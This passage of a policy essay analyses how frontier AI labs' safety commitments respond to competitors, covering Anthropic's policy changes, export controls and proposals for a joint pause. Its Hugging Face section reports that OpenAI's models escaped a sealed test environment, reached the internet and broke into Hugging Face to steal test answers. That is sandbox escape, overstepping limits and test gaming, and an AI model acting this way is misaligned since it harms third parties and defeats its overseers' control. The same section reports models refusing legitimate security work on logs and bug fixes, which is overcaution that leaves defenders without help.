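| Google DeepMind | Other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |
| Meta (2025) | The model would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | The model stays below the highest risk threshold |
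| Anthropic | All competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety | Anthropic matches or exceeds them, delaying its own models if necessary |

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out OpenAI's clause when it appeared. Under the conditions OpenAI attached, it would confirm that the risks had actually changed before relaxing its standards, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because it would let outsiders see standards falling. The promise to stay more protective is weaker if it means more protective than the rival, since OpenAI could then lower its safeguards whenever the rival did.

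Google DeepMind compares its safeguards with other labs' only where people might misuse a model. For models that could automate AI research or act against their developers, it considers the model's tendencies and how well the safeguards work, and does not mention rivals' safeguards. This fits the point about substitution. To protect weights from theft, however, it may accept security that matches what other labs apply to similar models, whatever the danger. If security fell across the industry, Google DeepMind could lower its own without breaking its policy.

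Under Anthropic's appendix, by contrast, good behaviour by competitors would oblige Anthropic to do more. The appendix's two firmest commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic alone has such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If competitors also have such models and all of them can make that case, Anthropic will match them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to catch up but does not commit to delaying development.

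A replicating lab could cancel both of Anthropic's firm commitments. It would end Anthropic's significant lead by coming close behind, and if it reached the same level without publishing any tests, Anthropic would lack strong evidence that all its competitors were safe. Moonshot is the kind of competitor that could do both, because it has no published framework and its model is about three months behind.

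### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted this approach on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the earlier promise to pause training or delay release if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it moved stronger security, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals.

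The old pledge was always conditional. Williams and Freund trace its escape clause to a footnote in the 2023 version, which covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer. The second version extended the clause to cover any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under those versions, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if others didn't follow. It now starts from looser requirements and tightens them if others do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

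Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective-action problem. It says that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's announcement also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. The company's models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but this ambiguous evidence made a weak case for action. Anthropic also blamed a political climate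 that favoured competitiveness over safety, and said a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a costly pause. They disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises, without adding similar reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse changes it had made in version 3.0.

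Chinese replication was probably not the direct cause. Anthropic announced the change a day after accusing three Chinese labs of distilling its models, but it didn't connect the two events or mention any Chinese lab in its explanation. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Open-weight models were then about four months behind on average, so the phrase fits OpenAI and Google better than DeepSeek or Moonshot. The promises Anthropic gave up also concerned models more capable than any then available, and its American rivals were the most likely to build those first.

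Replication may still have contributed indirectly. Competition with China is a large part of Washington's case for putting competitiveness first, and Anthropic named that political climate among its reasons. Google DeepMind's clause is more closely connected to replication. It refers to public models that are highly capable and have few mitigations, a description that fits GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 much better than Claude or GPT.

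Version 3.0 also dropped the old policy's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without setting a formal threshold. That spring, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking skill, even though its published policy set no threshold for that danger. Z.ai and Moonshot likewise limited releases later in the year without a published threshold for the danger involved. So a lab that loosens its written policy doesn't always take less care in practice.

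### Tighter access

Access to American models became tighter in several ways in 2026, including the restriction of Mythos. Distillation gave the labs another reason to watch their customers. In October 2024, according to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard that then applied to its models, because they were not yet dangerous enough to need it. By early 2026 it was tracing distillation across thousands of accounts.

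The US government first chose a voluntary approach. An executive order in early June told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Developers could give the government confidential access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days.

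On 12 June the government went much further and used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models. At about the same time, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI later judged equal to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skill. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 could therefore download a weaker but capable replacement. Export controls like these can keep the most advanced capabilities from foreign attackers until open models catch up, but they also send legitimate foreign customers to the labs that are catching up.

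By July the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models in the United States. Chatham House objects that a ban would mainly hurt American startups, and cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. In the filter example, a ban would bring back some of the customers who left but few of the attackers, who would ignore it. American labs would lose less business by keeping their safeguards, but the safeguards would not prevent many more attacks.

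### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a large platform where developers share open models and datasets, turned to a replicated model during an attack because of a safeguard. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. It then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

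Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the log to closed frontier models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

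Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had done so during an internal test. They had escaped from a sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The safeguards on another American lab's models got in the way of the investigation into the attack.

This is good evidence that the feedback exists, since the safeguard was the direct reason for the switch, but weaker evidence of how often customers leave. Hugging Face had expert staff and its own hardware, which many companies under attack would lack. It also had another reason to prefer GLM-5.2: running the model on its own hardware kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

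Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. A provider could keep such customers by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. The filters would still protect against strangers but would hinder defenders less.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew a broader conclusion from the incident, arguing that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive for tasks like these, because reading logs and fixing bugs mostly help defenders and a free substitute exists. It doesn't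 justify removing limits on building exploits, at which Kimi K3 was far behind.

OpenAI responded to the summer's events by tightening its rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. It spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning intended for deployment, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and stopped many other projects until they met a tougher security standard. In August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the clause about competitors.

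OpenAI took these steps within weeks of Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights, so replication doesn't always lead labs to lower their standards. But the two-week pause used up little of OpenAI's lead over Moonshot, which was several months. The hold on the largest run is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had given no end date for it.

Law limits how far an American lab can relax its standards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework showing how its practices meet California's law and the European Code of Practice. A lab can revise its own promises when a competitor behaves badly, but it can't waive a legal duty. The Chinese startups largely escape those duties in practice, so American labs still face competitive pressure on their standards.

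### Proposals for a joint slowdown

If no lab can risk a long pause alone, several might pause together. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company was worried about AI that designs its own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped, and did not propose to stop alone.

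In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

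Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theory to describe the labs' position. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to each of two labs and a continued race is worth 2. If one lab continues while the other pauses, it gets 4 and the paused lab gets 1. Each lab does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Inspections alone would not solve this, because each lab would still gain 1 by breaking an agreement to pause. The agreement would also need a penalty larger than that gain.

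But if continuing alone is worth only 2.5, because the lab that continues also fears an accident, each lab prefers to pause as long as the other does. Reliable inspections could then be enough to keep both paused. Anthropic's proposal relies on verification, so it works best if the labs see their situation this way. If they don't, governments would have to penalize labs that continue.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to halt development, which is another reason governments may be necessary.

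An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that the kind of pause Anthropic describes would need both American and Chinese participation. The capability lag supports this, because if American labs stopped for six months and Moonshot, three months behind, kept up its pace, Moonshot would finish three months ahead. That calculation probably overstates the danger. A follower makes some of its progress by copying published methods and training on the leader's outputs. It would have less to copy during a pause and so would slow down, though nobody knows by how much.

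Chinese labs would also have reason to reject a pause that kept them in second place. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when anyone develops AI above a specified level of capability. A lab below that level could keep working until it got there. This should make the limit easier for China to accept but harder for American labs, which would lose their lead. The AI Futures Project has proposals for the United States alone as well as for an international agreement, so it doesn't require China's consent to start.

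A joint pause would also have to cover more than the largest training runs. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on building exploits between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through post-training, without a new base model. Anyone with the published weights can attempt further post-training, including people whose lab or government never signed the agreement.
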